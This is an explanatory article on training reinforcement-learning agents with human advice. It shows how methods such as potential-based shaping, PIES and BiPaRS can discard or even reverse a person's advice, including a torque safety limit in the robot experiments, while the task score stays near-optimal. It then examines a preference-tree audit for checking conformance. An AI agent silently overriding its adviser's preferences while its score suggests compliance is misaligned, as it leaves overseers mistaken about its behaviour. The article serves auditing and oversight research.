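# Why a good task score can hide whether an agent took in human advice, and how to audit its implied preferences

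## How an agent is trained on a task reward and human advice

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a reward, a number that rates what it did, and it changes its behaviour to increase the total. Developers often build a person's advice into the reward, because the task reward alone may come too rarely or too late to learn from. *Advice conformance verification* means checking how far the agent's preferences agree with that advice. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati, 2022) named this problem and gave a first worked example.

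In that example, a simulated humanoid robot learns to walk while a person says that they prefer it upright. Even if the robot ends up walking well, it may not have taken the advice. Verma and colleagues' robot scored close to the optimum under a reward that ranked bent postures above straight ones.

### States, rewards and returns

A *state* is the situation the agent is in at one moment, and an *action* is what it does next. In the Farama Foundation's version of the humanoid task, the agent receives the state as 348 numbers and acts by setting 17 torques at the joints. Its goal is to walk forward as fast as it can without falling. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in that run.

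After each action the environment returns a *task reward*, R, which for the humanoid mostly reflects speed. The Farama Foundation's *mo humanoid* page splits this reward into parts, listing forward velocity with a weight of 1.25 and a penalty for effort with a weight of 0.1. Neither part directly measures posture. The foundation's guide to *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes a setting for the range of heights within which a robot counts as healthy, but a robot that stays within that range can stoop without being penalized for it. A preference for an upright robot therefore has to enter the training from another source.

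Agents seldom go for the next reward alone. They learn to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory with the later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, and a large γ gives more weight to later ones. If the robot walks upright at a steady pace and earns 1 at each of three steps, its return with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it instead starts slowly, bends forward and speeds up, earning 0, 1 and 3, its return is 0 + 0.9 + 2.43 = 3.33.

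The *task score* is the total task reward that an agent collects in evaluation, here 3 for the upright run and 4 for the bent one. Advice is not part of the calculation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this as the classical arrangement, in which developers train the agent on the task reward plus an extra term, then judge it on the task reward alone.

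### What advice looks like

John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker" in 1959, and around 1980 other researchers worked out a general procedure for machines to take advice. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists its five steps: obtain the advice, convert it into an internal representation, convert that into a usable form, integrate it with what the system already has, and judge the advice's value. The system can discard the advice at the last step, and the procedure doesn't include telling the adviser the result.

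Najar and Chetouani define advice as any teaching signal that a person can give without performing the task, which excludes demonstrations. *Action advice* tells the agent what to do. A person might tell a robot to straighten its knee now, or write an if-then rule before training starts. *Approval signals* judge what the agent has just done, for example with a number between −1 and 1 or with "correct" or "wrong". In the TAMER framework, a person watches the agent and repeatedly answers yes or no to its choices. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a person giving this kind of feedback need not know how to solve the task, as long as they can recognise a good result. For *pairwise preferences*, a person picks the better of two states or two trajectories.

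Comparisons suit an audit especially well because an audit examines the order of an agent's preferences. A demonstration implies only that the demonstrated run is better than other runs from the same starting state, whereas a person can compare any two runs. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can therefore narrow down the possible reward functions further than demonstrations or corrections can, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Developers can also combine forms of advice. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and signals to stop.

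### Adding the advice to the reward

A list of choices is not yet a reward, and the learning algorithm needs a number at every step. A widely used conversion appears in Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a function F on the assumption that the probability of a person choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

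$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum F_1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum F_1\right) + \exp\left(\sum F_2\right)}$$

where each sum adds up F over the steps of one clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and chess players know something very like it as the Elo rating. If the two clips have equal totals, the predicted probability is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by 1, it is 73%; if it is ahead by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts F until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The result is an *advice reward*, which gives a number to any state and action, including many that the person never saw. (There are other routes from choices to numbers. Verma and colleagues derived their F from a knockout tournament between states.)

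Christiano and colleagues used the fitted function as the agent's whole reward. Where there is also a task reward, developers can add the two:

$$\tilde{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) + z(s,a)\,F(s,a)$$

The sum is the *shaped reward*, which the agent trains on, and z is the *advice weight*. In common practice, the weight is a single number for all the advice, and finding a good value can take a lot of time and computation (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025, *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*). In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) let the weight vary with the state and action. The training process tunes their z for the task reward only, and z can be any real number, including zero and negative numbers. Verma and colleagues used this method for their humanoid, with a weight that depends on the state.

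Carelessly added rewards can wreck the task. Bahrpeyma recounts an early experiment with a simulated bicycle, in which a reward for making progress led the agent to ride in circles, collecting that reward over and over instead of reaching its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (the *potential*), and pay the agent for the discounted change in it:

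$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the current state and s′ is the next one. This *potential-based shaping* doesn't change which policies are optimal for the task if developers add it to R at full weight, keep the potential fixed, and handle the end of an episode correctly. If Φ is 1 for an upright robot and 0 for a bent one, and γ is 0.9, then straightening up adds 0.9 to the reward and slumping subtracts 1.

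### The order that a reward implies

Developers write reward functions to train agents, but every reward function also ranks states by their immediate reward and trajectories by their returns. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a reward function and discount factor together rank one trajectory above another exactly when the first has the higher expected return. An agent's *implied preferences* are the rankings that follow from its shaped reward or its behaviour. A person's *stated preferences* are how they say they rank the same states or trajectories.

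The advice weight can decide which of the two earlier short runs scores higher. Let F be 1 in every upright state and 0 in every bent one, and suppose the robot stays bent throughout the second run. On the task reward alone, the bent run scores 3.33 and the upright run 2.71. A constant weight z adds 2.71z to the upright run, so the upright run scores higher once z exceeds about 0.23. At z = 0.1, the advice raises the upright run's score, but the bent run still scores higher, contrary to the person's advice.

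At z = 0.5, the upright run ranks above the bent one, 4.07 to 3.33, as the person prefers. But the upright run's final state has a shaped reward of 1.5, while the bent run's has 3, so an auditor who compared only final states would reach the opposite verdict on the same agent from one who compared whole runs. The ranking also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the task reward alone puts the upright run first, 1.75 to 1.25, even without the advice.

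Stated preferences usually leave many pairs of trajectories unranked. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a set of them as a partial ordering of trajectories. A reward function, by contrast, ranks every pair or scores the two equally. An audit can compare the two orderings directly only where the person has expressed a view. F can rank the remaining pairs, but it is a fitted guess at what the person wants, so an agent can follow F closely and still go against the person wherever the guess is wrong.

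### Where an auditor can look

An auditor with full access to R, F and the learned values of z can inspect the shaped reward in each state and see what the training encouraged in each posture. But rewards read one step at a time can mislead. Under the potential-based reward above, a robot that stays upright receives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at each step, and a robot that stays bent receives 0, so the advice reward seems to favour stooping even though the person's potential is higher for standing. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, set the factor γ in the shaping term to 1 because discounting there can make learning unstable. This also removes the misleading difference between the two postures, but it loses the formal guarantee.

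The auditor can instead rank whole trajectories by their returns under the shaped reward. Returns include the rewards that follow a state, so a small penalty for standing still does not determine the ranking by itself. The auditor needs the discount factor and a set of trajectories that the person has also ranked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares human and reward-induced preferences in this way, over the same pairs of trajectories.

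The auditor can instead watch what the agent does. This requires no access to the reward, and the agent's behaviour is what ultimately affects people. But behaviour is harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues note that, in practice, approximations and exploration heuristics keep learning algorithms from reaching the truly optimal policy in reasonable time. A robot that stoops may have trained on a reward that favours stooping, or it may have trained too briefly on a reward that favours standing.

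These sources of evidence are not interchangeable, because behaviour does not preserve all the information in the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers various objects that can be computed from a reward function and catalogues which changes to the reward leave each one unchanged. Potential-based shaping, the familiar case, changes the immediate rewards but not the optimal policies. Two agents can therefore behave alike even though their rewards rank individual states differently, so a finding of agreement means little until the auditor says what they examined.

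### Conformance, success and good advice

*Advice conformance* is the extent to which the agent's implied preferences agree with the person's stated ones. It is separate from task success, as the running humanoid of Jeon and colleagues shows on a small scale. They rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and regular joint positions, once directly and once in potential-based form. On average, they found no significant difference in how well the two versions followed the commanded speeds and turns, so the tracking results did not reveal that the robots ran at different heights. The robot with the direct rewards averaged 0.596 metres, and the other averaged 0.639. The gap is modest, almost 5% of the robot's total height, and the form of the reward may not explain all of it, because the two versions also gave the height term different weights (2 and 1).

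Conformance also doesn't show that the advice was good, since an agent can follow advice perfectly and run worse as a result. When Jeon and colleagues raised the weights of the direct rewards, to as much as ten times the tuned values, the policies overfitted to those rewards and did worse on the rest. The reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, which they found unsurprising because a running body naturally banks and sways. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that a reward for walking like a human may prevent a robot from discovering a faster way to move.

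Verma and colleagues call the preference for standing "bad advice", meaning only that it does not match the task reward. They allow that it may make sense to the person who gave it. Someone who wants the robot to carry a tray, for example, has a reason to want it upright, which a reward for forward speed leaves out. For that person, poor conformance would be a sign that the task reward is missing something.

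## Why a high task score does not show that the advice was followed

Since the task score counts only R, the expected score of a policy π is

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The formula contains neither F nor z, so two policies that earn the same task reward get the same score, however differently they treat the advice.

Suppose a humanoid can walk upright at 2 metres per second with an unweighted effort of 5, or bent at 2.4 metres per second with an unweighted effort of 10. With the weights given earlier, 1.25 on speed and 0.1 on effort, and leaving out the other terms, it earns 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 per step upright and 3 − 1 = 2 per step bent, so both gaits score 2,000 over 1,000 steps. If F gives a reward of 1 for every upright step, the upright gait earns 1,000 in advice reward and the bent gait earns nothing. An advice weight of 0.5 would put the upright gait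 ahead, 2,500 to 2,000, and a weight of −0.5 would put the bent gait ahead, 2,000 to 1,500, but the task score would be 2,000 in both cases.

A score can sometimes show that an agent did not follow advice. If a robot was advised to walk upright, the best possible upright gait scores 2,000, and the robot averages 2,400, it must be bending at least some of the time. But finding the 2,000 limit requires a separate search for the best upright gait. A high score proves that the robot stays upright only if every policy that scores as high also stays upright.

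This matters beyond cases where two gaits happen to get the same task score, because developers have designed several training methods to keep the score high whatever the advice is. These methods differ in what they do with the advice.

### Advice that cannot change the best policy

Potential-based shaping pays the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. Along a run, these payments cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

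The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. After discounting, these amounts are equal and cancel, so only the starting state's potential remains.

The potential in the earlier example is 1 for an upright robot and 0 for a bent one. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts upright and stays upright receives −0.1 at every step, which adds up to −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1 after discounting. A robot that starts upright but slumps at the first step receives −1 at once and 0 from then on. The advice adds −1 to both returns, so it cannot change which is higher or break a tie between them.

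The advice can change how fast the agent finds a good policy, which is the reason for using it. It can also slow the agent down. Bahrpeyma cites 2023 work by Gupta and colleagues that identified settings in which potential-based shaping substantially impairs performance. Someone who wants the robot to finish its training upright gets no lasting help from this form of reward, even though the advice stays in the shaped reward at full weight throughout. A positive advice weight therefore does not prove that the advice influenced the final policy.

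### A guarantee that turned out to be wrong

People would usually rather reward the moves they like than specify a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *dynamic potential-based advice*, a way to turn any such reward into a potential. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a function Φ(s,a) that estimates the future total of the advice reward with its sign flipped. The agent then receives the discounted change in Φ as an added reward. These added rewards sum to minus the potential, so flipping the sign gives the advised actions a bonus.

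That bonus now differs between actions in the same state, so the agent has to remove it by adding Φ back before choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues held that the agent should add back the *initial* Φ. On their view, if Φ started at zero, the agent had nothing to add back and the optimal policy stayed the same.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that the earlier derivation is mistaken because it holds only for the first step of training. The rewards added from any time t onward sum to −Φ at time t, so the current potential biases the agent's estimates. Suppose the advised action is worth 1 on the task and another action is worth 2, while Φ has reached −2 for the advised action and 0 for the other. The agent's shaped estimates are then 3 and 2, so it picks the worse action. Adding the current Φ to each estimate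 restores the task values of 1 and 2.

In a test on a grid of four squares, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent with dynamic potential-based advice did not settle on the shortest route, even with extra exploration. The corrected version found the route, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential grows more negative as the advice comes in, so the amount the agent adds back exceeds the bonus it received earlier, which discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

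The 2015 experiments used only helpful advice, on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task, and the agents learned quickly. Those results were valid, but they did not show what the method would do with bad advice, which nobody had tested.

### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns one set of values, Q, from R and a separate set, Φ, from the advice. It combines them only when it picks an action, choosing the one that maximises

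$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

where Φ again has its sign flipped. The factor ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C = 5, the advice has full influence in the first episode, 80% in the second and none from the sixth onwards. After that the agent acts on the task values alone.

On the four-square grid, the agent found the shortest route despite the bad adviser, and it learned somewhat faster with a good adviser than with none. Behboudian and colleagues found that good advice sped up learning more clearly on a grid of 400 squares and in pole balancing. Advice can therefore help during training and still leave no preference behind, so an auditor who inspected the finished agent's reward function would find only R.

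Behboudian and colleagues set C to 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, which requires knowing in advance which is which. In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) replaced the schedule with an ongoing comparison of returns with and without the advice. In their simplest version, the agent flips a fair coin before each episode to decide whether to follow the advice or its own task values. Once the average return from the advised episodes falls below the average from the others, the agent drops the adviser permanently. Satsangi and Behboudian note that an unlucky sample can eliminate a good adviser this way. The agent would still learn the task, so the adviser could not tell from its final score that the advice had been dropped.

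*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) uses simulated learners that ignore some of the advice they receive, depending on an adjustable "obedience" setting. When the advice is inconsistent, less obedient learners collect more reward.

### Learning how much the advice should count

The methods so far cancel advice or let it expire. Hu and colleagues wanted to keep the parts that help, and their method can also turn advice around. This is the method behind Verma and colleagues' humanoid, and its full name is bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping, or BiPaRS. The "levels" are two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

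$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta = \arg\max_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta'}}\left[R(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,F(s,a)\right]$$

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and φ is the set in the function that produces the advice weight. The lower level, on the right, trains the policy on the shaped reward. The upper level adjusts the advice weights so that the resulting policy earns as much *task* reward as possible. The upper objective does not include agreement with the person, so F affects it only by changing the policy.

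Training alternates between the two levels:

1. The agent runs its policy, collects shaped rewards, and changes θ to θ′ so as to earn more of them.
2. The algorithm works out how a small change in the weights would have altered that update.
3. The agent runs the new policy and estimates Q(s,a), the task return that follows each action, with the advice left out.
4. The algorithm changes the weights in whatever direction would have made actions with a high task return more likely. Then the cycle repeats.

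In the *meta-gradient* version, the algorithm adds up the weighted advice that each sampled action i brought, at once and in the steps t that followed:

$$A_i = \sum_t \gamma^t\, z_{i,t}\, F_{i,t}$$

The second step then estimates the effect of the weights on the new policy as

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \phi} \approx \alpha \sum_i u_i\, \frac{\partial A_i}{\partial \phi}$$

where α is the policy's learning rate and u_i is the gradient of the action's log-probability, the direction in which θ has to move to make action i more likely. The fourth step changes φ in proportion to

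$$\sum_j Q_j\, {u'_j}^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \phi}$$

where j runs over the actions that the new policy took, and u′_j is the same kind of direction for that policy. From left to right, the three factors are the task return of an action, the effect of the policy on how likely the action is, and the effect of the weights on the policy. If a higher weight makes profitable actions more likely, the weight rises. If it makes them less likely, the weight falls.

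In a simple example, a robot chooses once between bending, which earns a task reward of 1, and standing, which earns 0. The person's advice gives a reward of 1 for standing, weighted by z, which starts at 1. The shaped rewards are equal, so the robot bends half the time. Its policy has a single parameter θ, and a higher θ makes bending more likely. Raising z by one unit would lower the next θ by 0.25α, and each unit of θ is worth 0.25 in expected task reward, so the slope of task reward with respect to z is −0.0625α. The algorithm therefore lowers z, and the robot begins to bend more often.

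This does not stop at z = 0, where bending is ahead by 1 in shaped reward. At z = −1, bending is ahead by 2, which moves the policy towards bending even faster, so the slope stays negative below zero. The slope approaches zero only as the robot comes to bend nearly every time. By then, the person's preference for standing may be acting as a penalty on standing.

If the two postures had earned the same task reward, the slope would have been zero and the weight would have stayed at 1. BiPaRS discards or reverses advice only where doing so raises the score. Those are the cases where a person would most need to know that their advice wasn't followed.

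Hu and colleagues built two further versions. *Explicit mapping* gives the weight to the policy as an extra input, so the algorithm can directly compute how the policy responds to the weight. *Incremental meta-gradient learning* also accounts for how earlier rounds of weight changes affected the current policy.

### Reversed advice on a balancing pole

Hu and colleagues first tried the method on cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The task reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Every weight started at 1. They trained each agent for 1.2 million steps and averaged the results over 20 runs.

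The weights rose when the agent received helpful advice, a reward of 0.1 for pushes that straighten the pole. In the version of the task where the agent can vary its force continuously, the average weight reached 1.5 under the meta-gradient method and 1.8 under the incremental one. In the version with a fixed set of pushes, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, received no advice and levelled off at 170 steps, while the agents with advice came close to 200.

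The next experiment made the advice harmful by subtracting 0.1 from the agent's reward whenever the pole became straighter. Naive shaping, which adds the advice at full weight, and dynamic potential-based advice both scored low throughout training. With continuous forces, explicit mapping reached 130 steps, while the two meta-gradient versions reached about 180, roughly the same as PPO without advice. With the fixed set of pushes, the meta-gradient versions did better than PPO. Their average weights on the advice had become negative. A weight of −1 turns the 0.1 penalty for straightening the pole into a 0.1 reward, which is essentially the helpful advice from the first experiment.

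So a person who had told the agent not to straighten the pole would have seen it balance for 180 of 200 steps. The advice had even been useful, because an agent can learn from consistently wrong advice by doing the opposite. When Hu and colleagues kept the learned weights and used them to train new policies, those policies learned faster and ended up performing better than PPO without advice.

In another test, the advice was good when the pole leaned right and bad when it leaned left. A single weight for all states had worked very well in the earlier tests, but here it did worse than weights that could vary by state. Hu and colleagues mapped the learned weights for 100 states and found that they changed considerably with the cart's position and the pole's angle. This makes it hard to audit an agent from one summary number, because the average weight can be positive even if the advice is reversed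 in some states.

### When the advice was a safety limit

It's hard to object to what happened in cartpole, since nobody wants a pole-balancing agent to drop the pole. The experiments with simulated robots are less comfortable. Hu and colleagues took five standard tasks (Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) and gave each robot the advice reward

$$F(s,a) = w\left(0.25 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}|a_i|\right)$$

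where a_i is the torque at joint i, L is the number of joints, and w is a constant that brings F to the same scale as the task reward. The robot gains when its average torque is below 0.25 and loses when it is above. Ignoring w, an average torque of 0.15 earns 0.10 and an average of 0.40 costs 0.15.

The formula comes from earlier research that used it as a safety constraint. Hu and colleagues said openly that they were not using it for that purpose, but to see what their method would do when the advice conflicted with the task reward. In Hopper, the two meta-gradient versions scored far better than the other methods tested, but they also raised the torque, as the BiPaRS agents did in Walker2d. The torque in Hopper fell before it rose, so the agents first moved towards the advice and then away from it. In Swimmer and HalfCheetah, torque kept falling during training, but more slowly.

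Rising torque shows that behaviour moved against the advice, but not whether the weights turned negative or only became small, since a robot that ignores the advice may also push harder as it learns to move faster. The difference hardly matters to someone relying on the limit. If low torque protects a motor, or a person standing beside the robot, the Hopper agents with the best scores gave up some of that protection.

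The algorithm has no means of telling the torque limit apart from the cartpole advice. It compares both with R, and in both cases it lowers the weight where the advice costs task reward. Whether the advice was a mistake or a legitimate concern that R leaves out is a question about the person's reasons, and the person's reasons are not among its inputs. (A hard constraint would at least take the limit out of this bargaining.)

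Hu and colleagues suggest looking at the learned weights, which they say indicate the quality of the rewards a designer supplied and can help the designer understand the problem. This is good advice for an auditor too, provided that "quality" means only usefulness for the task reward.

### When a conflict does lower the score

How much a score hides depends on the training method. Naive shaping with a fixed weight hides the least. Suppose that, of the two gaits discussed earlier, the bent one earns 2.4 per step and the upright one earns 2. At a fixed weight of 0.3, the bent gait has the higher shaped reward, 2.4 to 2.3, and the robot scores 2,400. At 0.5, the upright gait leads by 2.5 to 2.4, and the score drops to 2,000. The robot loses 400 points by following the advice, and a developer who compares it with one trained on R alone will see the difference.

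Task performance can suffer more when people give their feedback live. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated car had to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The car received a reward of −1 for each step, and a person's approval added 1, so an approved step had a net reward of 0. If a person approved every step, the rewards would no longer favour getting out quickly. The study cites earlier findings that people teaching machines tend to reward more than they punish, and that agents can come to favour the human's rewards over those of the environment.

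When the advice conflicts with the task and the weight is fixed, a low score can be a sign that the agent followed the advice, while a score near the maximum suggests that the weight was too small to matter. Under BiPaRS, the score doesn't show this conflict because training adjusts the weight until the score recovers. An auditor can therefore learn little from a score of 2,400 without knowing both how the developers set the weight and that the advice conflicts with the task. Advisers often won't know about the conflict, and they can't detect it from a near-optimal score.

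### What evaluations report

Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey covers twelve families of methods, most of them with rewards that change during training, and still counts potential-based shaping, PIES and bi-level methods among the options. Bahrpeyma presents PIES as the replacement for dynamic potential-based advice and repeats the PIES guarantee that, under the stated conditions, the agent reaches an optimal policy even when the advice is misleading. The survey describes bi-level methods as suited to cases where the supplied knowledge may be unreliable, and lists the heavy computation they need as their main drawback. These methods also lack a proof that they preserve the optimal policy, because they search for weights by task return and can fail to find the best ones. Hu and colleagues tuned only the weights, while Gupta and colleagues tune the reward function itself. A 2024 system by Ma and colleagues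 trains a second agent to produce the added rewards and judges it by the first agent's task return.

The survey also proposes nine reporting criteria for future studies, including comparisons with an unshaped agent and with the best fixed potential, equal tuning budgets and enough random seeds. None of them requires checking whether the finished agent's preferences agree with the adviser's. The closest is a test with deliberately misleading advice, in which a good method's performance should degrade gracefully. An agent that ignored all advice would pass that test. The comparison with an unshaped agent would catch it, but only because good advice would bring no gain in speed or score, so an agent that used good advice early and abandoned it later would pass both tests.

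These criteria are a proposal, and Bahrpeyma did not check published papers against them, so the survey does not show how many evaluations report on the use of advice. Among the papers discussed here, Hu and colleagues plotted average weights in cartpole and torque for the robots, and without those plots the reversals would have gone unnoticed. Behboudian and colleagues plotted episode length, which was enough to test whether advice would damage the optimal policy. An agent that ends up disregarding its adviser counts as a success in that test.

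### Who gets the credit

Verma and colleagues worry that when an agent asks for a person's advice and then succeeds, the person may come to believe that the advice was the reason. The adviser would then expect the wrong behaviour from the agent and overrate the advice, which could be dangerous if the adviser's safety depends on that behaviour.

The supposition is plausible, but they did not test it. They support it with the general observation that people form expectations of an agent by watching it. In their study, they tested whether 20 participants could see from diagrams that the agent's preferences differed from the human's. They did not ask anyone who had given advice how much of the agent's success they attributed to that advice.

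Two other studies are more relevant because they asked people who had just trained an agent how well it had used their input. In the experiment with the car in the valley, ten students gave approval signals and ten told the car which way to accelerate. Afterwards they rated how well the agent had followed their advice, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports higher ratings from the students who had recommended actions. This may be because the car carried out every recommended action at once, whereas an approval only adjusted a reward, and the effect might appear much later or not at all. That suggests people judge whether an agent uses their advice by what they can see it do immediately. But the experiment had no agent that performed well while disregarding its trainer, so it can't show whether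 success alone would have earned a high rating.

*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) had participants train two agents that used their instructions in different ways. Participants thought one agent used their input more clearly and immediately, was more intelligent, and was better at doing the task as they intended. That agent also trained faster and earned more reward, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input. This link between perceived uptake and actual performance is what we would expect if Verma and colleagues' supposition were right, but also if the better agent really did make better use of the instructions.

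A person who asks for an upright robot and then watches it stoop across the room probably won't think it took the advice. People seem more likely to wrongly believe that their advice was followed when they see only a score, or when the advice concerns something hard to see, such as torque. They may also deserve some credit for the result. With PIES, good advice speeds up learning even though none of it remains in the final policy, so an adviser could correctly believe they helped but still be mistaken about what the agent now prefers.

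To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to hold the score constant. Each adviser could train one of two agents that finish with the same score, where one follows the advice and the other follows its opposite. The advisers would then say how much credit they deserve for the agent's performance and what they expect it to do next. If the two groups gave the same answers, the advisers would be basing the credit they claim on the score.

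## Building the agent's preference tree and comparing it with the person's

Verma and colleagues wanted to correct an adviser's mistaken beliefs directly. In their *advice conformance verification* problem, the agent has to give the adviser some assurance about how far it follows their advice and let them inspect which parts it gave up for the sake of the task.

Verma and colleagues propose running the same knockout tournament twice between states of the robot. In the first, a person picks the winner of each match. In the second, the state with the higher shaped reward wins. Each tournament produces a *preference tree*, a diagram of which states beat which, and the person looks for differences between the two trees.

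### The person's tournament

The procedure starts with a sample of states. Earlier studies usually drew them uniformly at random, which for a walking robot can produce many nearly identical postures. Verma and colleagues leave the sampling method open and suggest clustering as a later improvement, to show the person more varied states.

The states then need opponents. Verma and colleagues set up the tournament with the Braverman–Mossel model, using each state's task reward as its playing strength. But Stanton and Vassilevska Williams, in *Manipulating Single-Elimination Tournaments in the Braverman-Mossel Model*, define this as a model of match results, which doesn't determine who meets whom. The players have a hidden order of ability, and the weaker player wins any match with probability p, which is less than 1/2. At p = 0.1, the stronger player wins nine matches out of ten. Verma and colleagues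 use a high p to get a random tournament, which probably means they drew the first pairings more or less at random. A plain shuffle would also produce random pairings and would be easier to repeat.

They chose a high p because they were worried about rigging, since whoever sets the first pairings can sometimes decide the winner. A high p is an odd remedy, because more upsets increase the number of players an organiser can make win. Stanton and Vassilevska Williams proved that in large tournaments, even a small chance of upsets usually lets an organiser who knows every result in advance find a winning bracket for almost any player in the top half.

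The arrangement of the bracket can change the winner only if the results are inconsistent. A reward function gives each state a number, so the state with the highest number wins the agent's tournament from any starting position (leaving ties aside). But a person might prefer posture 1 to posture 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, in which case the winner depends on the bracket.

The person sees two pictures at a time in a web interface and chooses the posture they prefer. They then compare the winners in the same way until one is left. With eight states, this takes 7 choices, while comparing every pair would take 28.

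### From the bracket to a tree and a reward

A tournament bracket lists a player again after each win, so the champion of a four-player bracket appears three times. The preference tree lists each state only once. To build it, an algorithm starts from the champion and works down the bracket, skipping repeats and placing each loser below the state that beat it. Each link is weighted by the difference between the two states' heights in the bracket. Height most naturally means the highest level a state reached, with first-round losers at 0.

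Suppose the four postures are straight, leaning, crouched and bent, and the first matches are straight against bent and leaning against crouched. The person picks straight and leaning, then straight in the final. Straight has height 2, leaning has height 1, and the other two have height 0. In the tree, straight is at the top, with links down to leaning (weight 1) and bent (weight 2). Leaning has a link down to crouched (weight 1).

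The next step turns the tree into numbers, working from the bottom up:

$$T_r(s) = \begin{cases} -r_b & \text{if } s \text{ has no states below it} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|C(s)|}\displaystyle\sum_{c \in C(s)} \left[T_r(c) + r_e\, w_{sc}\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

C(s) is the set of states directly below s, w is the weight of the link, and r_b and r_e are positive constants whose values Verma and colleagues don't give. If both constants are 1, bent and crouched get −1, leaning gets −1 + 1 = 0, and straight gets the average of 0 + 1 and −1 + 2, which is 1.

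The two terms in that average are equal, and this is no accident. Adding a link's weight to the value below it always gives the same total, so the whole formula reduces to

$$T_r(s) = r_e \times \text{height}(s) - r_b$$

In a full bracket, a state's height is the number of matches it won, so the reward depends partly on how the states were paired. If straight had met leaning in the first round, leaning would have received −1, the lowest value in the tree, although it is the person's second choice. With eight states paired at random, the person's top two states meet in the first round one time in seven.

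The agent will also visit countless states that were never in the tournament. For these, the paper gives

$$F(s) = \min_{s'}\; d_{sim}(s,s') \cdot T_r(s') \cdot T_d(s')$$

where s′ runs over the states in the tree, d_sim is a measure of similarity such as cosine similarity, and T_d is the depth of s′ in the person's tree. Taken literally, this can't reward anything. If the similarities are all positive, the smallest product comes from a state that lost its first match, because its T_r is negative. A perfectly straight robot would still receive a penalty, though a smaller one the less it resembled the losers.

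F may have been meant to find the most similar state in the tree and use its value, but the depth factor then causes a different problem. In an eight-state tournament with both constants at 1, the champion has T_r = 2 and the beaten finalist has T_r = 1. If the top of the tree counts as depth 1, a new state that looks just like the champion gets 2 × 1 = 2, and one that looks just like the finalist gets 1 × 2 = 2. If the top counts as depth 0, the state that looks like the finalist scores higher, 1 to 0. So F can misrepresent the person's preferences before any training. An auditor should check F against the person's own choices before attributing a mismatch to the advice weight.

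### The agent's tournament

The agent trains on R + zF while BiPaRS adjusts the weight z in each state to raise the task return. The audit can run at any point in training because it needs only the current shaped reward. The first pairings stay the same, and the state with the higher shaped reward advances from each match.

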